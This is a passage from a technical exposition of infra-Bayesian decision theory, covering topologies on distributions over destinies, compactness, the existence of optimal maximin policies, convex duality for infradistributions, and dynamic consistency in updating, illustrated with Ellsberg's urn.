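The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference |P(B) − Q(B)| over all events B. On a finite set of outcomes, it is half the sum of |P({x}) − Q({x})| over all outcomes x.

Convergence in the weak topology is a less strict condition. Distributions Pₙ converge weakly to P when E_Pₙ[f] converges to E_P[f] for every bounded continuous function f. On destinies with finitely many actions and observations, this happens exactly when the probability of every finite history under Pₙ converges to its probability under P. The Kantorovich-Rubinstein metric, also called the Wasserstein distance, measures this kind of closeness. It is the largest difference |E_P[f] − E_Q[f]| over all 1-Lipschitz functions f, and it equals the smallest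 average distance that probability must be moved to turn P into Q.

Suppose P puts all its probability on a destiny h and Q puts all of its on h′, and the two destinies first differ at time n. The event "the destiny is h" has probability 1 under P and 0 under Q, so their total variation distance is 1 for every n. The function that maps x to its distance from h is 1-Lipschitz, with value 0 at h and γⁿ at h′. No 1-Lipschitz function can differ by more than γⁿ between these two points, so the Kantorovich-Rubinstein distance between P and Q is γⁿ, or about 0.001 for γ = 1/2 and n = 10.

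Total variation distance can be just as large when a small error is present from the first step. For example, an endless series of fair coin flips and a series in which heads has probability 0.501 have total variation distance 1, because the long-run frequency of heads distinguishes them with certainty. But one can couple the coins so that they disagree on any given flip with probability only 0.001. With γ = 1/2, the average distance between the two sequences is then 0.001/(1 − 0.999/2), or about 0.002, and the Kantorovich-Rubinstein distance is no larger.

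Diffractor and Vanessa work with the weak topology mainly because, under it, a hypothesis that stays accurate for a very long time is close to the truth. An agent smaller than its world may have such a hypothesis, though it can't expect to have one that matches the world perfectly. This is the right notion of closeness for an agent that discounts, because discounted reward is 1-Lipschitz, so its expectations under two measures can't differ by more than the Kantorovich-Rubinstein distance between them. Total variation would matter to an agent that cared about long-run frequencies for their own sake. The weak topology also pairs measures with continuous functions, which the duality behind infradistributions requires.

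### Compact credal sets and Prokhorov's theorem

A family of distributions is tight if, for every ε > 0, some compact set has probability at least 1 − ε under every member. The point masses on the numbers 1, 2, 3, … are not tight, because any compact set contains only finitely many of these numbers. Prokhorov's theorem states that on a complete separable metric space, a family is tight exactly when every sequence in it has a weakly convergent subsequence. On a compact space every family is tight, because the whole space can serve as the compact set. Since the space of destinies is compact, the set of all distributions over it is weakly compact, and so is every weakly closed subset, including every credal set.

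One can also prove this directly for destinies. There are countably many histories, so any sequence of distributions has a subsequence along which the probability of every history converges. The limits are still consistent with one another, so they define a measure by the extension theorem.

Compactness guarantees that Murphy has a worst distribution to pick. The expectation of a continuous reward varies continuously over the credal set, so some member attains the minimum. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) gives a version for classification, in which each input comes with a credal set of label distributions. The input space need not be compact, but the paper fixes one distribution over inputs and allows finitely many labels, which makes the set of joint distributions tight. This set is weakly compact, and members of it attain both the best and the worst case.

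Weak closure restricts what a hypothesis can express. The hypothesis "a token will eventually appear" is the set of all distributions that give this event probability 1. This set is closed in total variation but not weakly closed. It contains the point masses on destinies whose first token comes at time n, and as n grows these converge weakly to the point mass on a destiny with no tokens. In fact, every distribution is a weak limit of members of the set, because one can copy it for N steps and then insert a token, which changes it by at most γᴺ. The closed version of the hypothesis therefore rules nothing out. A maximin agent with discounted reward loses nothing by this, because Murphy could already postpone the token for as long as he liked. To get a hypothesis that does rule something out, a designer has to set a deadline, such as "a token appears within 100 steps". The earlier constraints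 "every other bit is 0" and "every run lasts at least ten flips" don't have this problem, since any violation shows up after finitely many steps.

The Hausdorff metric extends a distance between distributions to a distance between credal sets. The Hausdorff distance between two sets is the smallest r such that every member of each set lies within r of some member of the other. For example, suppose one credal set for a single coin flip allows probabilities of heads from 0.25 to 0.75, and another allows 0.30 to 0.90. Their Hausdorff distance is 0.15, because the member farthest from the other set has probability 0.90, and the closest member of that other set has probability 0.75.

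If two credal sets over destinies lie within r of each other in the Hausdorff metric built on the Kantorovich-Rubinstein distance, their lower expectations of discounted reward differ by at most r. The member of one set with the lowest expected reward lies within r of some member of the other set, and that second member's expected reward is at most r higher. The second set's lower expectation is therefore at most r above the first's, and swapping the two sets gives the reverse bound.

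*Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (2025) uses compactness of this kind to study whether a credal set stabilizes when an agent repeatedly revises it. Its fixed-point theorems apply to an abstract revision rule, so anyone with a concrete update rule still has to check that it has the required continuity or order properties.

### Credal sets as partial information

*A Domain-Theoretic Foundation for Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets* (Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian, 2026) studies the same sets using domain theory, a branch of the theory of computation. Domain theory deals with objects that a computer can only approximate, and orders them by how much information they carry. The paper orders compact credal sets on a compact metric space by reverse inclusion, so a smaller set carries more information and a set containing a single distribution carries the most.

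They treat events as partially known too. An event is a pair of disjoint open sets, one of outcomes that definitely belong to the event and one of outcomes that definitely don't. In one of their examples, a sensor reading between 0 and 1 is definitely critical between 0.8 and 0.85 and definitely not critical below 0.7 or above 0.95. If readings are uniformly distributed, the event's probability lies between 0.05 and 0.25. For a credal set, the lower end of the interval is the smallest probability that any member assigns to the first open set, and the upper end is 1 minus the smallest probability that any member assigns to the second.

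The map from credal sets to these intervals is Scott-continuous, so as a sequence of credal sets shrinks towards its intersection, the intervals shrink towards the interval of the intersection. A program can therefore compute a valid, if wide, interval from a rough outer approximation of a credal set and tighten it later.

Edalat and colleagues propose convex polytopes for the approximations, because only the vertices then need to be checked. One example uses four beta distributions on the interval from 0 to 1, with parameters (2, 5), (5, 2), (3, 3) and (0.5, 0.5). The probabilities they assign to the range from 0.4 to 0.6 are about 0.19, 0.19, 0.37 and 0.13, so the lower probability of that range over all their mixtures is about 0.13. The paper gives the four probabilities as 0.525, 0.498, 0.365 and 0.239. Only the third is right, and the paper's lower bound of 0.371 for a related conditional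 probability should be about 0.217.

Polytopes with finitely many vertices can approximate every credal set from outside when there are finitely many outcomes, but not on destinies, because there the set of all distributions has every point mass as a vertex. One can instead enclose the distributions over the first N steps in a polytope, leave later steps unconstrained, and then increase N. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) also deals with finite representations, but the implementation it describes stores a-measures, which add a constant to a scaled probability measure.

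### The space of policies

A policy makes a choice at every history, so the space of policies is a product with one factor for each history. In the product topology, a sequence of policies converges when the choices converge at each history. For deterministic policies with finitely many actions, this means that for any N, the policies eventually agree with the limit on all histories shorter than N. They may still differ from it on longer histories.

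Tychonoff's theorem states that a product of compact spaces is compact in the product topology. The distributions over a finite set of actions form a closed and bounded subset of Euclidean space, which is compact. The space of all policies is a product of such sets, one for each history, so it is compact. The space of deterministic policies is also compact.

Gelb's next post, on credal sets, defines a deterministic policy only on histories that the policy itself can produce. If a policy starts by pulling left, it needs no rule for what to do after "right, token". Gelb described the space of such policies as a subset of the product space. A reader objected that the space should instead include all rules defined on every history, with two rules counted as the same policy when they agree on the histories they can produce. This correction, which makes the space a quotient of the product space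 rather than a subspace, was accepted in the reply.

The difference matters for the proof because a quotient of a compact space is always compact, but a subset need not be. A deterministic agent's past actions follow from its past observations, so a policy is a choice of action for each finite sequence of observations. With two actions, two observations and two steps to plan, a rule assigns an action to each of five histories, so there are 32 rules. Only three observation sequences are relevant (none yet, token, nothing), so the 32 rules represent eight policies.

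### Why a best policy exists

A continuous function on a compact space attains its maximum, so to prove that a given environment has an optimal policy, we only need to show that expected discounted reward V(π) is a continuous function of the policy π.

Let V_N(π) count only the rewards from the first N steps. It is a sum over finitely many histories, and each term is a product of finitely many probabilities, so it changes continuously with the policy. Now let policies πₙ converge to π. By the triangle inequality,

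|V(πₙ) − V(π)| ≤ |V(πₙ) − V_N(πₙ)| + |V_N(πₙ) − V_N(π)| + |V_N(π) − V(π)|.

The first and last terms are at most γᴺ. Given any ε > 0, choose N so that γᴺ < ε/3, and then n large enough that the middle term is also below ε/3. The whole difference is then below ε, which proves continuity.

The *proof section to an introduction to reinforcement learning* follows the same plan but uses the dominated convergence theorem to control the first term. The theorem gives a separate cutoff N for each policy, but the proof requires one cutoff for the whole sequence. The bound γᴺ provides one because it is the same for every policy and environment.

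The optimal policy can also be deterministic. Tossing a coin between left and right at each of two steps is the same as choosing one of four fixed plans with probability 1/4 each, and the best plan does at least as well as the average. The proof section extends this to infinite time by writing any random policy as a countable mixture of deterministic ones. This isn't quite right, because an agent that tosses a coin at every step spreads its probability over uncountably many plans. The conclusion still holds, because there are only finitely many deterministic plans over N steps, so one of them does at least as well as the random policy, up to an error of γᴺ. As N grows, the error goes to zero, and by compactness some deterministic policy attains the best value.

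The argument also extends to maximin. If two deterministic policies agree on all histories shorter than N, their values differ by at most γᴺ in every environment. Their worst-case values over any set of environments therefore also differ by at most γᴺ, as do the averages of their worst-case values under a prior. Both quantities are continuous in the policy, so a best policy exists and the set of best policies is closed.

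Discounting is essential here because an optimal policy may not exist without it. Suppose a machine gives nothing until the agent first pulls the right lever. If the agent does so after n left pulls, the machine drops a token with probability n/(n + 1) at that step and at every later one. An agent maximizing its long-run average reward always gains by waiting one more step but gets nothing if it waits forever, so it has no optimal policy. With discounting, pulling right after n left pulls is worth γⁿ × n/(n + 1), and for γ = 0.99 the best choices are n = 9 and n = 10, which tie at about 0.82.

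### Which topology the continuity proof needs

Under a causal law, each policy has a credal set over destinies, and Gelb's post claims that this set varies continuously with the policy. The post's main text introduces the Hausdorff metric using total variation, but its proof section uses the Kantorovich-Rubinstein metric.

The claim is true only for the second choice, the Kantorovich-Rubinstein metric. Let π be "always pull left" and πₙ be "pull left n times, then right forever". The policies πₙ converge to π in the product topology. But in every environment, the event "the agent pulls right at some point" has probability 1 under πₙ and 0 under π. The total variation distance is therefore 1 for every n, and the credal sets never get closer. In the Kantorovich-Rubinstein metric, the distance is at most γⁿ, because the two policies produce the same distribution over the first n steps.

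The main text also defines total variation by a sum over single outcomes. This formula fails on destinies, because two quite different distributions can both give every single destiny probability zero, so the sum is zero. Neither error affects the existence of an optimal policy, but a reader who takes the main text literally cannot complete the proof.

### Infinite sets of actions

Kosoy suggests counting a coin toss as a single decision. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between two levers then has infinitely many actions, one for each bias of the coin, and the result of the toss becomes part of the observation. The actions usually have to form a compact Polish space, meaning a compact space that has a countable dense subset and whose topology comes from a complete metric. The interval of biases from 0 to 1 is an example.

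The metric γᵗ no longer works, because it assigns distance 1 to two destinies whose first actions are biases of 0.5 and 0.5001. A suitable replacement is the largest value, over all times t, of γᵗ times the distance between the two destinies' steps at time t. With this metric the space of destinies is compact again.

For the value to be continuous, we must now assume that the environment's response varies continuously with the action. Without this assumption, a best action may not exist. For example, if a bias of b earns an expected reward of b for every b below 1 and nothing at b = 1, no action is best, even though the set of biases is compact.

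The quotient also becomes more important. Suppose the first actions chosen by policies πₙ approach π's first action without equalling it. The policies then reach different histories from π, so convergence at each fixed history does not constrain what they do next. This difficulty disappears if policies depend only on past observations. With finitely many possible observations, there are still only countably many finite observation sequences, and the earlier proof works with small changes. If the observations also form a continuum, convergence at each sequence is no longer enough to control expected reward, and proving that a best policy exists requires a different argument.

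## Convex duality and infradistributions

On a finite set of outcomes, a credal set and its lower expectation carry the same information, so an agent can store a belief in either form. Infra-Bayesianism extends this result from finite sets to spaces such as the space of destinies, and from credal sets to a larger family of beliefs called infradistributions. According to *infra-Bayesianism*, a page on the mathematics wiki nLab, infradistributions generalise credal sets, which generalise probability distributions.

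The agent needs the larger family when it updates. Suppose the agent faces a choice only if a coin lands heads, and it lands heads. When planning before the toss, the agent also counted the reward it would receive on tails, and Murphy's choice of the worst case depended on that reward. A set of distributions over the remaining outcomes cannot record that reward, so an infradistribution attaches a number to each measure to account for it.

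### Reward functions and signed measures

Let X be a compact metric space, such as the space of destinies when there are finitely many actions and observations. C(X) is the space of continuous functions from X to the real numbers, and the distance between two functions is the largest gap between their values at the same point. When X is the space of destinies, discounted reward is one of these functions. If X has only two outcomes, 0 and 1, a function is a pair of numbers (f₀, f₁) and C(X) is a plane.

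*Separation theorems in locally convex spaces* defines the dual of a space as the set of all continuous linear functionals on it, where a linear functional is a map to the real numbers that respects sums and multiples. On the plane, every linear functional sends (f₀, f₁) to m₀f₀ + m₁f₁ for some fixed numbers m₀ and m₁, so the dual is another plane, whose points are the pairs (m₀, m₁). For example, (0.3, 0.7) is a probability distribution, and (2, −1) is a signed measure, which can assign negative amounts to outcomes.

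By the Riesz-Markov theorem, the same holds on any compact metric space. Every continuous linear functional on C(X) is integration against exactly one finite signed measure m, and we write m(f) for the integral of f. The measure has no negative part exactly when f ≤ g implies m(f) ≤ m(g), and it is a probability distribution if m(1) = 1 as well. The rewards need to be continuous because, if the agent also had to value every bounded discontinuous reward, the dual would include set functions that are additive over finitely many disjoint events but not over countably many.

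### A separating hyperplane is a bet

In a plane, one can always draw a line between a closed convex set and a point outside it. For the coin whose probability of outcome 1 lies between 1/4 and 3/4, the credal set is the segment from (1/4, 3/4) to (3/4, 1/4). The distribution (0.1, 0.9) lies outside this segment, and the line m₀ = 0.2 separates it from the segment. The line corresponds to a bet with reward function (1, 0), which gives reward 1 on outcome 0 and nothing on outcome 1. Its expected reward is 0.1 under the outside distribution and at least 0.25 under every member of the credal set.

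In infinite dimensions, the Hahn-Banach theorem provides the separating hyperplanes. It extends a continuous linear functional from a subspace to the whole space, so for any point outside a closed convex set, some continuous linear functional strictly separates the two. *Separation theorems in locally convex spaces* notes that the extension can fail unless the space is locally convex, meaning that every point has arbitrarily small convex neighbourhoods. C(X) and the space of signed measures with the weak topology are both locally convex. *Fenchel-Rockafellar duality theorem, one ring to rule'em all!* (2019) uses the same separation step to prove a general duality theorem that includes linear programming duality.

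The choice of topology on signed measures caused an early error. Kosoy and Appel first used the Kantorovich-Rubinstein metric, and a reader objected that some continuous rewards then give discontinuous functionals. The reader's example was the cube root of x on the interval from 0 to 1. The signed measure with mass √n at 1/n and −√n at 0 has distance at most √n × 1/n = 1/√n from zero, which shrinks as n grows, but its value for the cube root is √n × n^(−1/3) = n^(1/6), which grows without limit. Kosoy and Appel switched to the weak topology, under which every continuous reward gives a continuous functional by definition.

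### Describing a curve by the lines above it

A function is concave if its graph never dips below a straight line joining two of its points. Let h(x) equal x for x between 0 and 1/2, and stay at 1/2 from there up to x = 1. For each slope m, lower a line of that slope until it touches the graph, and record the height b at which it crosses x = 0. A line of slope 1 has b = 0, one of slope 1/2 touches the corner and has b = 1/4, and one of slope 0 has b = 1/2. In general,

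b(m) = the maximum of h(x) − mx over all x.

Up to signs, this is the Legendre-Fenchel conjugate of h. The lines determine the curve because at every x the lowest line has height h(x). If h had a dip, the lines would pass over it, and the lowest line at each x would give the smallest concave function above h instead. Worst-case values are always concave, so this doesn't happen to them.

For beliefs, a reward function f replaces x and a signed measure m replaces the slope. Let L be the lower expectation of the coin above. Every distribution in the credal set has b = 0. The distribution (0.1, 0.9) lies outside the set and has b = 0.15, the amount by which its expectation for the bet (1, 0) falls short of L(1, 0) = 0.25.

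### A-measures and their signed version

An a-measure is a pair (λμ, b) made of a probability distribution μ, a scale λ ≥ 0 and an offset b ≥ 0. It gives the reward function f the value λE_μ[f] + b. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, the offset records value from branches of the history that an observation has ruled out. If λ + b = 1, one can think of the a-measure as a lottery in which the agent faces μ with probability λ and gets the full reward of 1 with probability b. The scale may exceed 1, in which case this interpretation no longer works.

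The lower expectation of f over a set B of such pairs is

E_B(f) = the greatest lower bound of m(f) + b over all (m, b) in B.

Murphy picks a pair instead of a distribution. If every pair has λ = 1 and b = 0, the resulting value is the lower expectation of a credal set.

An sa-measure is a pair (m, b) in which m may have a negative part, provided that b is at least the total size of that part. This condition ensures that m(f) + b is never negative for a reward function f with values between 0 and 1, because m(f) is lowest when f is 1 where m is negative and 0 elsewhere, and b is large enough to offset that minimum. For example, if m = (−1/2, −1/2) and b = 1, the value is 1 − (f₀ + f₁)/2. This would be a strange belief, since the value would fall when the reward for every outcome rose. The theory uses sa-measures as differences between a-measures.

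### Upper completion and minimal points

Different sets of pairs can give the same worst case for every reward. To get one set for each belief, the theory adds every pair that Murphy would never need. For example, a fair coin is the pair with m = (1/2, 1/2) and b = 0, and its value is never more than 1 because rewards are at most 1. The pair with m = 0 and b = 1 always has the value 1, so Murphy doesn't need it if he has the coin. It is the coin's pair plus the sa-measure with m = (−1/2, −1/2) and b = 1.

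Adding an sa-measure to a pair never lowers its value for a reward between 0 and 1. The upper completion of B consists of all sums of a member of B and an sa-measure. When B is closed and convex, these sums are exactly the pairs one can include in B without changing its worst-case value for any such reward.

Murphy needs only the minimal points of a closed set B, which are the members that cannot be written as another member plus a nonzero sa-measure. Every member M of B is the sum of a minimal point and an sa-measure, which may be zero. The original proof uses Zorn's lemma, a form of the axiom of choice, but compactness gives a more direct argument. The members N of B for which M − N is an sa-measure form a weakly compact set, so one of them has the lowest value for the constant reward 1/2. Every nonzero sa-measure has a positive value for this reward. If the chosen N were not minimal, subtracting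 some nonzero sa-measure from it would therefore give another member of the compact set with a lower value, which is impossible.

The theory also requires every minimal point to be an a-measure, so both parts of each pair Murphy uses are nonnegative. This guarantees that raising the utility of every outcome never lowers the agent's worst-case expected utility.

### Normalisation

Like a probability distribution, an infradistribution must satisfy E(0) = 0 and E(1) = 1, where 0 and 1 inside the brackets are constant rewards. This means that, over its minimal points, the greatest lower bound of b is 0 and that of λ + b is 1.

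Normalising a set subtracts E(0) from every offset and then divides every pair by E(1) − E(0). Suppose the minimal points are m = (0.2, 0.2) with b = 0.3 and m = (0.1, 0.5) with b = 0.2. Then E(0) = 0.2 and E(1) = 0.7. Subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 0.5 gives m = (0.4, 0.4) with b = 0.2 and m = (0.2, 1) with b = 0. The second pair now has a scale of 1.2, so normalisation can produce scales above 1. The agent's preferences don't change, because normalisation shifts and rescales every lower expectation by the same amounts.

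Normalisation fails when E(0) = E(1). Murphy can then choose a pair with m = 0, which fixes the agent's reward regardless of the agent's actions. The Bayesian counterpart is conditioning on an event of probability zero.

### The duality theorem

An infradistribution is a non-empty, closed, convex, upper-complete set of sa-measures that is normalised, whose minimal points are a-measures, and whose lower expectation is uniformly continuous. The central theorem of the 2020 posts says that a function h on the continuous rewards between 0 and 1 is the lower expectation of an infradistribution exactly when

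- h is concave,
- h is monotone, so that f ≥ g implies h(f) ≥ h(g),
- h is uniformly continuous, and
- h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1.

The infradistribution is then the set of all pairs whose value is never below h:

H = {(m, b) : m(f) + b ≥ h(f) for every continuous f with values between 0 and 1}.

An ordinary probability distribution satisfies the same conditions and is also linear, so many constructions from probability theory carry over to infradistributions.

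Each pair in the set defines an affine function of f. The functional is the infimum of these functions, so it is concave. It is monotone because the minimal points of the set are a-measures, whose measure component is nonnegative.

The other direction uses a separation argument. Fix a reward f and ε > 0. The region on or below the graph of h is closed and convex, and the point at height h(f) + ε above f lies outside it. A hyperplane separates the two by the Hahn-Banach theorem. This hyperplane cannot be vertical, because it passes between two points directly above f, at heights h(f) and h(f) + ε. It is therefore the graph of a function g ↦ m(g) + b, where m is a signed measure by the Riesz-Markov theorem, which applies because X is compact. The pair (m, b) belongs to H, and its value for f is below h(f) + ε. Since ε was arbitrary, the lower expectation of f over H is h(f).

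This argument might produce measures with negative parts, but Murphy does not need them, because h is monotone. With two outcomes and m₀ negative, replacing m₀ by 0 and b by b + m₀ gives a new pair whose value for (f₀, f₁) is the old pair's value for (1, f₁). That value is at least h(1, f₁), which by monotonicity is at least h(f₀, f₁), so the new pair is also in H. The old pair is the new one plus a nonzero sa-measure, so it was not minimal.

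It remains to show that different infradistributions have different functionals. If a pair lies outside H, a continuous linear functional separates it from H, this time in the space of pairs with the weak topology. This functional has the form m(g) + cb for some continuous g and some number c, and it is lower at the outside pair than anywhere in H. It cannot be negative on any sa-measure, because adding large multiples of that sa-measure to a member of H would stay in H and make the functional unbounded below there. Applying this to a unit mass at x with b = 0, and to a negative unit mass at x with b = 1, gives 0 ≤ g(x) ≤ c. If c were 0, the functional would be zero everywhere and could not separate the pair from H. So c is positive, and g/c is a reward between 0 and 1 for which the outside pair has a lower value than every member of H. Any infradistribution containing that pair therefore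 has a lower worst-case value for this reward than H does.

If the scales of the minimal points are at most Λ, then changing every reward by at most δ changes h by at most Λδ, so h is Lipschitz. The minimal points then lie in a weakly compact set, so Murphy can always choose a pair that attains the minimum. Uniform continuity alone does not guarantee that such a pair exists. On two outcomes, the geometric mean h(f) = √(f₀f₁) meets all four conditions, and its minimal points are the measures with m₀m₁ = 1/4 and b = 0. For the reward (0, 1), h is 0, but the measure (5, 0.05) gives 0.05, (50, 0.005) gives 0.005, and none gives 0. The definition admits such cases because a limit of Lipschitz functionals need not be Lipschitz, and excluding them would leave the space of infradistributions incomplete.

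Kosoy and Appel expected that the elementary theorems about minimal points were already known in convex analysis, and they learned of the literature on imprecise probability only after developing the idea of using sets of distributions independently. Their main innovations were the offsets, which make consistent updating possible, and the link to reinforcement learning.

### A belief that no credal set represents

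Suppose Murphy has two options on the two-outcome space. He can make outcome 0 certain, or he can toss a fair coin that leads to outcome 1 on heads and gives the agent the full reward of 1 on tails. The a-measures are m = (1, 0) with b = 0, and m = (0, 1/2) with b = 1/2. The lower expectation is

h(f) = the smaller of f₀ and (1 + f₁)/2.

The table gives its height at points of the square of possible rewards.

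| | f₀ = 0 | f₀ = 0.25 | f₀ = 0.5 | f₀ = 0.75 | f₀ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ = 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| f₁ = 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| f₁ = 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The graph consists of two flat pieces that meet along the line f₀ = (1 + f₁)/2. The height depends only on f₀ to the left of this line and only on f₁ to the right. The bottom row is the curve that rises to 1/2 and then stays level.

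No credal set produces this graph. Halving every reward halves the lower expectation over a credal set, but here the rewards (1, 0) and (0.5, 0) both have the value 0.5.

The agent also violates Gilboa and Schmeidler's certainty-independence axiom, under which mixing two acts with the same constant never changes which one the agent prefers. It is indifferent between (1, 0) and a sure 0.5. If we mix each equally with a sure 0, the first becomes (0.5, 0), still worth 0.5, and the second becomes a sure 0.25, so the agent now prefers the first. This change is reasonable if the offset is reward from a branch that has already been settled, because the mixing halves the rewards still at stake but not the offset. That justification would not apply to an agent that could choose afresh over both branches.

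### Combining beliefs

A probabilistic mixture represents a prior over hypotheses. The mixture of infradistributions H₁ and H₂ with weights w and 1 − w contains every weighted average of one pair from H₁ and one pair from H₂. A function's lower expectation under the mixture is the same weighted average of its lower expectations under H₁ and H₂. With infinitely many hypotheses, the mixture has a bound on λ only if the weighted average of the hypotheses' bounds is finite.

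A Knightian mixture combines hypotheses without weights. It takes the union of their sets, then the convex hull, closure and upper completion, and its lower expectation is the smallest of theirs. Suppose one hypothesis gives heads probability 0.5 and another gives it 0.9. Under their equal probabilistic mixture, a bet that pays 1 on heads is worth 0.7 and a bet that pays 1 on tails is worth 0.3. Under the Knightian mixture, the bets are worth 0.5 and 0.1. The opposite operation, intersection, combines two constraints that both hold. The constraints may contradict each other, as when one hypothesis makes heads certain and the other makes tails certain. The two upper-complete sets still share some pairs, such as m = (1, 1) with b = 0. Under their intersection, each bet is worth 1, which is impossible under a single probability distribution.

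A pushforward carries a belief through a continuous map g from X to Y. Its lower expectation for a reward f on Y is the original lower expectation of f(g(x)). In terms of sets, it pushes each measure through g, keeps the offsets, and takes the upper completion if g does not map onto all of Y. Suppose one third of the balls in an urn are red, and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. If g merges black and yellow, the pushforward is a single distribution that gives the merged colour probability 2/3. If g merges red and yellow, the merged colour can have any probability between 1/3 and 1.

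Such operations are often easier to define using functionals. The duality theorem then guarantees that a matching set exists, and it is enough to check that a proposed set gives the required expectations. Unlike the product of two probability distributions, the product of two infradistributions can depend on their order. When the agent tossed a coin to guess the colour of a ball, the guess was worth 1/2 if Murphy had to choose the ball first and 0 if he saw the coin first. These two orders correspond to two different products.

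### Which points a program has to store

An infradistribution is an infinite set, but a computer may need to store only a few of its points. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* stores the extremal minimal points, which are the minimal points that are not mixtures of other points in the set. The value of a mixture lies between the values of the points it mixes, so one of those points is at least as bad for the agent as the mixture. For the coin with a probability between 1/4 and 3/4, it is enough to store the two endpoints, and for the belief in the table, the two a-measures.

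Extremal points of an upper-complete set are minimal. If a point equals M + S, where M is in the set and S is a nonzero sa-measure, it lies halfway between M and M + 2S, which are both in the set, so it isn't extremal. The raw update rule is linear, so it creates no new extremal points.

The list of extremal points isn't always short. The geometric mean has a curve of them, so a finite list can only approximate it. Probabilistic mixtures can also have many, since each way of choosing one point from every hypothesis may give a new extremal point. Ten hypotheses with two points each can give as many as 1,024 if there are enough outcomes. A program can avoid the long list by keeping the hypotheses separate and averaging their lower expectations.

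### Which upper completion to use

Adding all sa-measures makes sense only if rewards stay between 0 and 1. If rewards can be any bounded continuous function, then for a constant reward of 3, a fair coin has the value 3, while the pair with m = 0 and b = 1 has the value 1. Murphy would choose that pair over the coin because its value is lower, so the coin's upper completion must not contain it. The only pairs whose value is non-negative for every bounded reward are those with m = 0 and b ≥ 0. The second version of the theory therefore completes a set only by raising offsets, without using signed measures.

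By Appel's count, the two authors switched between the two versions about three times. In the first version, 0 and 1 are the worst and best possible rewards, so E(0) = 0 and E(1) = 1 is a natural normalisation. With unrestricted rewards, there is no reason to choose 1 rather than 10. The first version also seemed to suit a logic of infradistributions that they were developing. But Appel spent a month trying to make it work well with intersections, distances between infradistributions, and a product for unrelated beliefs, then gave up and adopted the second. In the second version, the sets representing certainty of heads and certainty of tails have an empty intersection. Minimal points are also easy to find, because one only has to lower a pair's offset until the pair leaves the set.

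The choice determines which beliefs count as the same, but an agent whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 acts the same under either version. Later work uses both versions, and Diffractor and Vanessa now describe the notation of their 2020 sequence as obsolete, so anyone comparing papers has to check which version each one uses.

In the second version, simple conditions on the minimal points correspond to equations for h, which show how an infradistribution differs from a credal set:

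| Every minimal point has | Equation for h | Name |
|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | h(af) = a·h(f) for a ≥ 0 | Homogeneous |
| λ = 1 | h(f + c) = h(f) + c for every constant c | C-additive |
| λ + b = 1 | h(1 + af) = 1 − a + a·h(1 + f) for a ≥ 0 | Cohomogeneous |
| λ = 1 and b = 0 | h(af + c) = a·h(f) + c for a ≥ 0 | Crisp, or a credal set |

Any two of the first three conditions imply the fourth. The belief that no credal set can represent is cohomogeneous but neither homogeneous nor C-additive.

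### Where the theorem fails without compactness

Kosoy and Appel also extended the theory to non-compact spaces, such as the natural numbers, but their first proof of duality for these spaces was wrong. Let h(f) be the lower limit of f(n) as n grows, roughly the highest reward that f(n) eventually stays above. This h is concave, monotone, Lipschitz and normalised, but no set of a-measures represents it.

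To see why, let fₖ be 0 up to k and 1 afterwards, so that h(fₖ) = 1 for every k. If a set of a-measures represented h, then h(0) = 0 would require one of them to have an offset below 1/2. The weight its measure gives to the numbers beyond k tends to 0 as k grows, so for large k its value on fₖ is below 1/2, which contradicts h(fₖ) = 1. This cannot happen on a compact space, because continuous functions that decrease to 0 at every point also do so uniformly, so their values under h would have to tend to h(0) = 0.

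Appel's repair adds the missing condition that when a family of rewards decreases to f, their lower expectations must decrease to h(f). This is exactly the condition that allows concave, monotone, Lipschitz functionals with constant 1 and h(0) ≥ 0 to be represented by a-measures. Appel put the proofs of the repaired theory at 115 pages and offered them on request instead of posting them, so outsiders have had less opportunity to check them than those for the compact case. For destinies with finitely many actions and observations, the original theorem holds without the repair.

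## Updating an infradistribution on evidence

A maximin agent can abandon its own plan if it updates a credal set by conditioning each distribution with Bayes' rule, as Ellsberg's three-colour urn shows. The offsets in an infradistribution are there to prevent this.

The urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent gets a reward of 1. If it isn't, the agent bets on black or red and gets a reward of 1 for being right.

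Let y be the proportion of yellow balls, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3. An agent that plans to bet on black wins if the ball is black or yellow, which has probability 2/3 for every y. An agent that plans to bet on red wins with probability 1/3 + y. The lower expectation of that plan is 1/3, so the maximin plan is to bet on black.

Then the agent hears "not yellow". Conditioning gives black a probability of (2/3 − y)/(1 − y), which is 2/3 if there are no yellow balls and 0 if there are 60. The probability of red ranges from 1/3 to 1. Black is now worth 0 and red 1/3, so the agent switches to red. If it foresees the switch, it values the game at 1/3, and it would give up to 1/3 of a reward to avoid hearing the announcement.

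Dynamic consistency prevents such reversals. If two plans differ only in what the agent does after a certain observation, the agent must rank them the same way before and after making it. A Bayesian satisfies this because the branches that the observation rules out add the same amount to the expected reward of both plans. In the urn example, Murphy picks y. For a bet on black, every y is equally bad before the announcement, but y = 2/3 is the worst afterwards because the agent no longer counts the reward from the 60 yellow balls.

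No conditioning rule that depends only on the outcomes still possible can solve this problem. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, show this by comparing two versions of a similar game. Suppose a yellow ball pays 0 instead of 1. A plan to bet on red is then worth 1/3 and a plan to bet on black 0, so the agent plans to bet on red instead of black. Once the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, both versions offer the same bets on the same balls. A rule that doesn't depend on the yellow branch must therefore rank the bets the same way in both versions, which contradicts one of the two plans.

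Conditioning can also leave an agent less certain no matter what it observes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) takes an example from Walley in which someone tosses a fair coin twice, and the second toss may depend on the first in any way. Before the first toss, the second has probability 1/2 of landing heads. After the first toss, whether it lands heads or tails, that probability may be anything from 0 to 1. This is called dilation, which occurs when every possible result of an observation widens the range of probabilities for some event. The urn is not a case of dilation, because hearing "yellow" would rule out a red ball.

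### Keeping the reward from excluded branches

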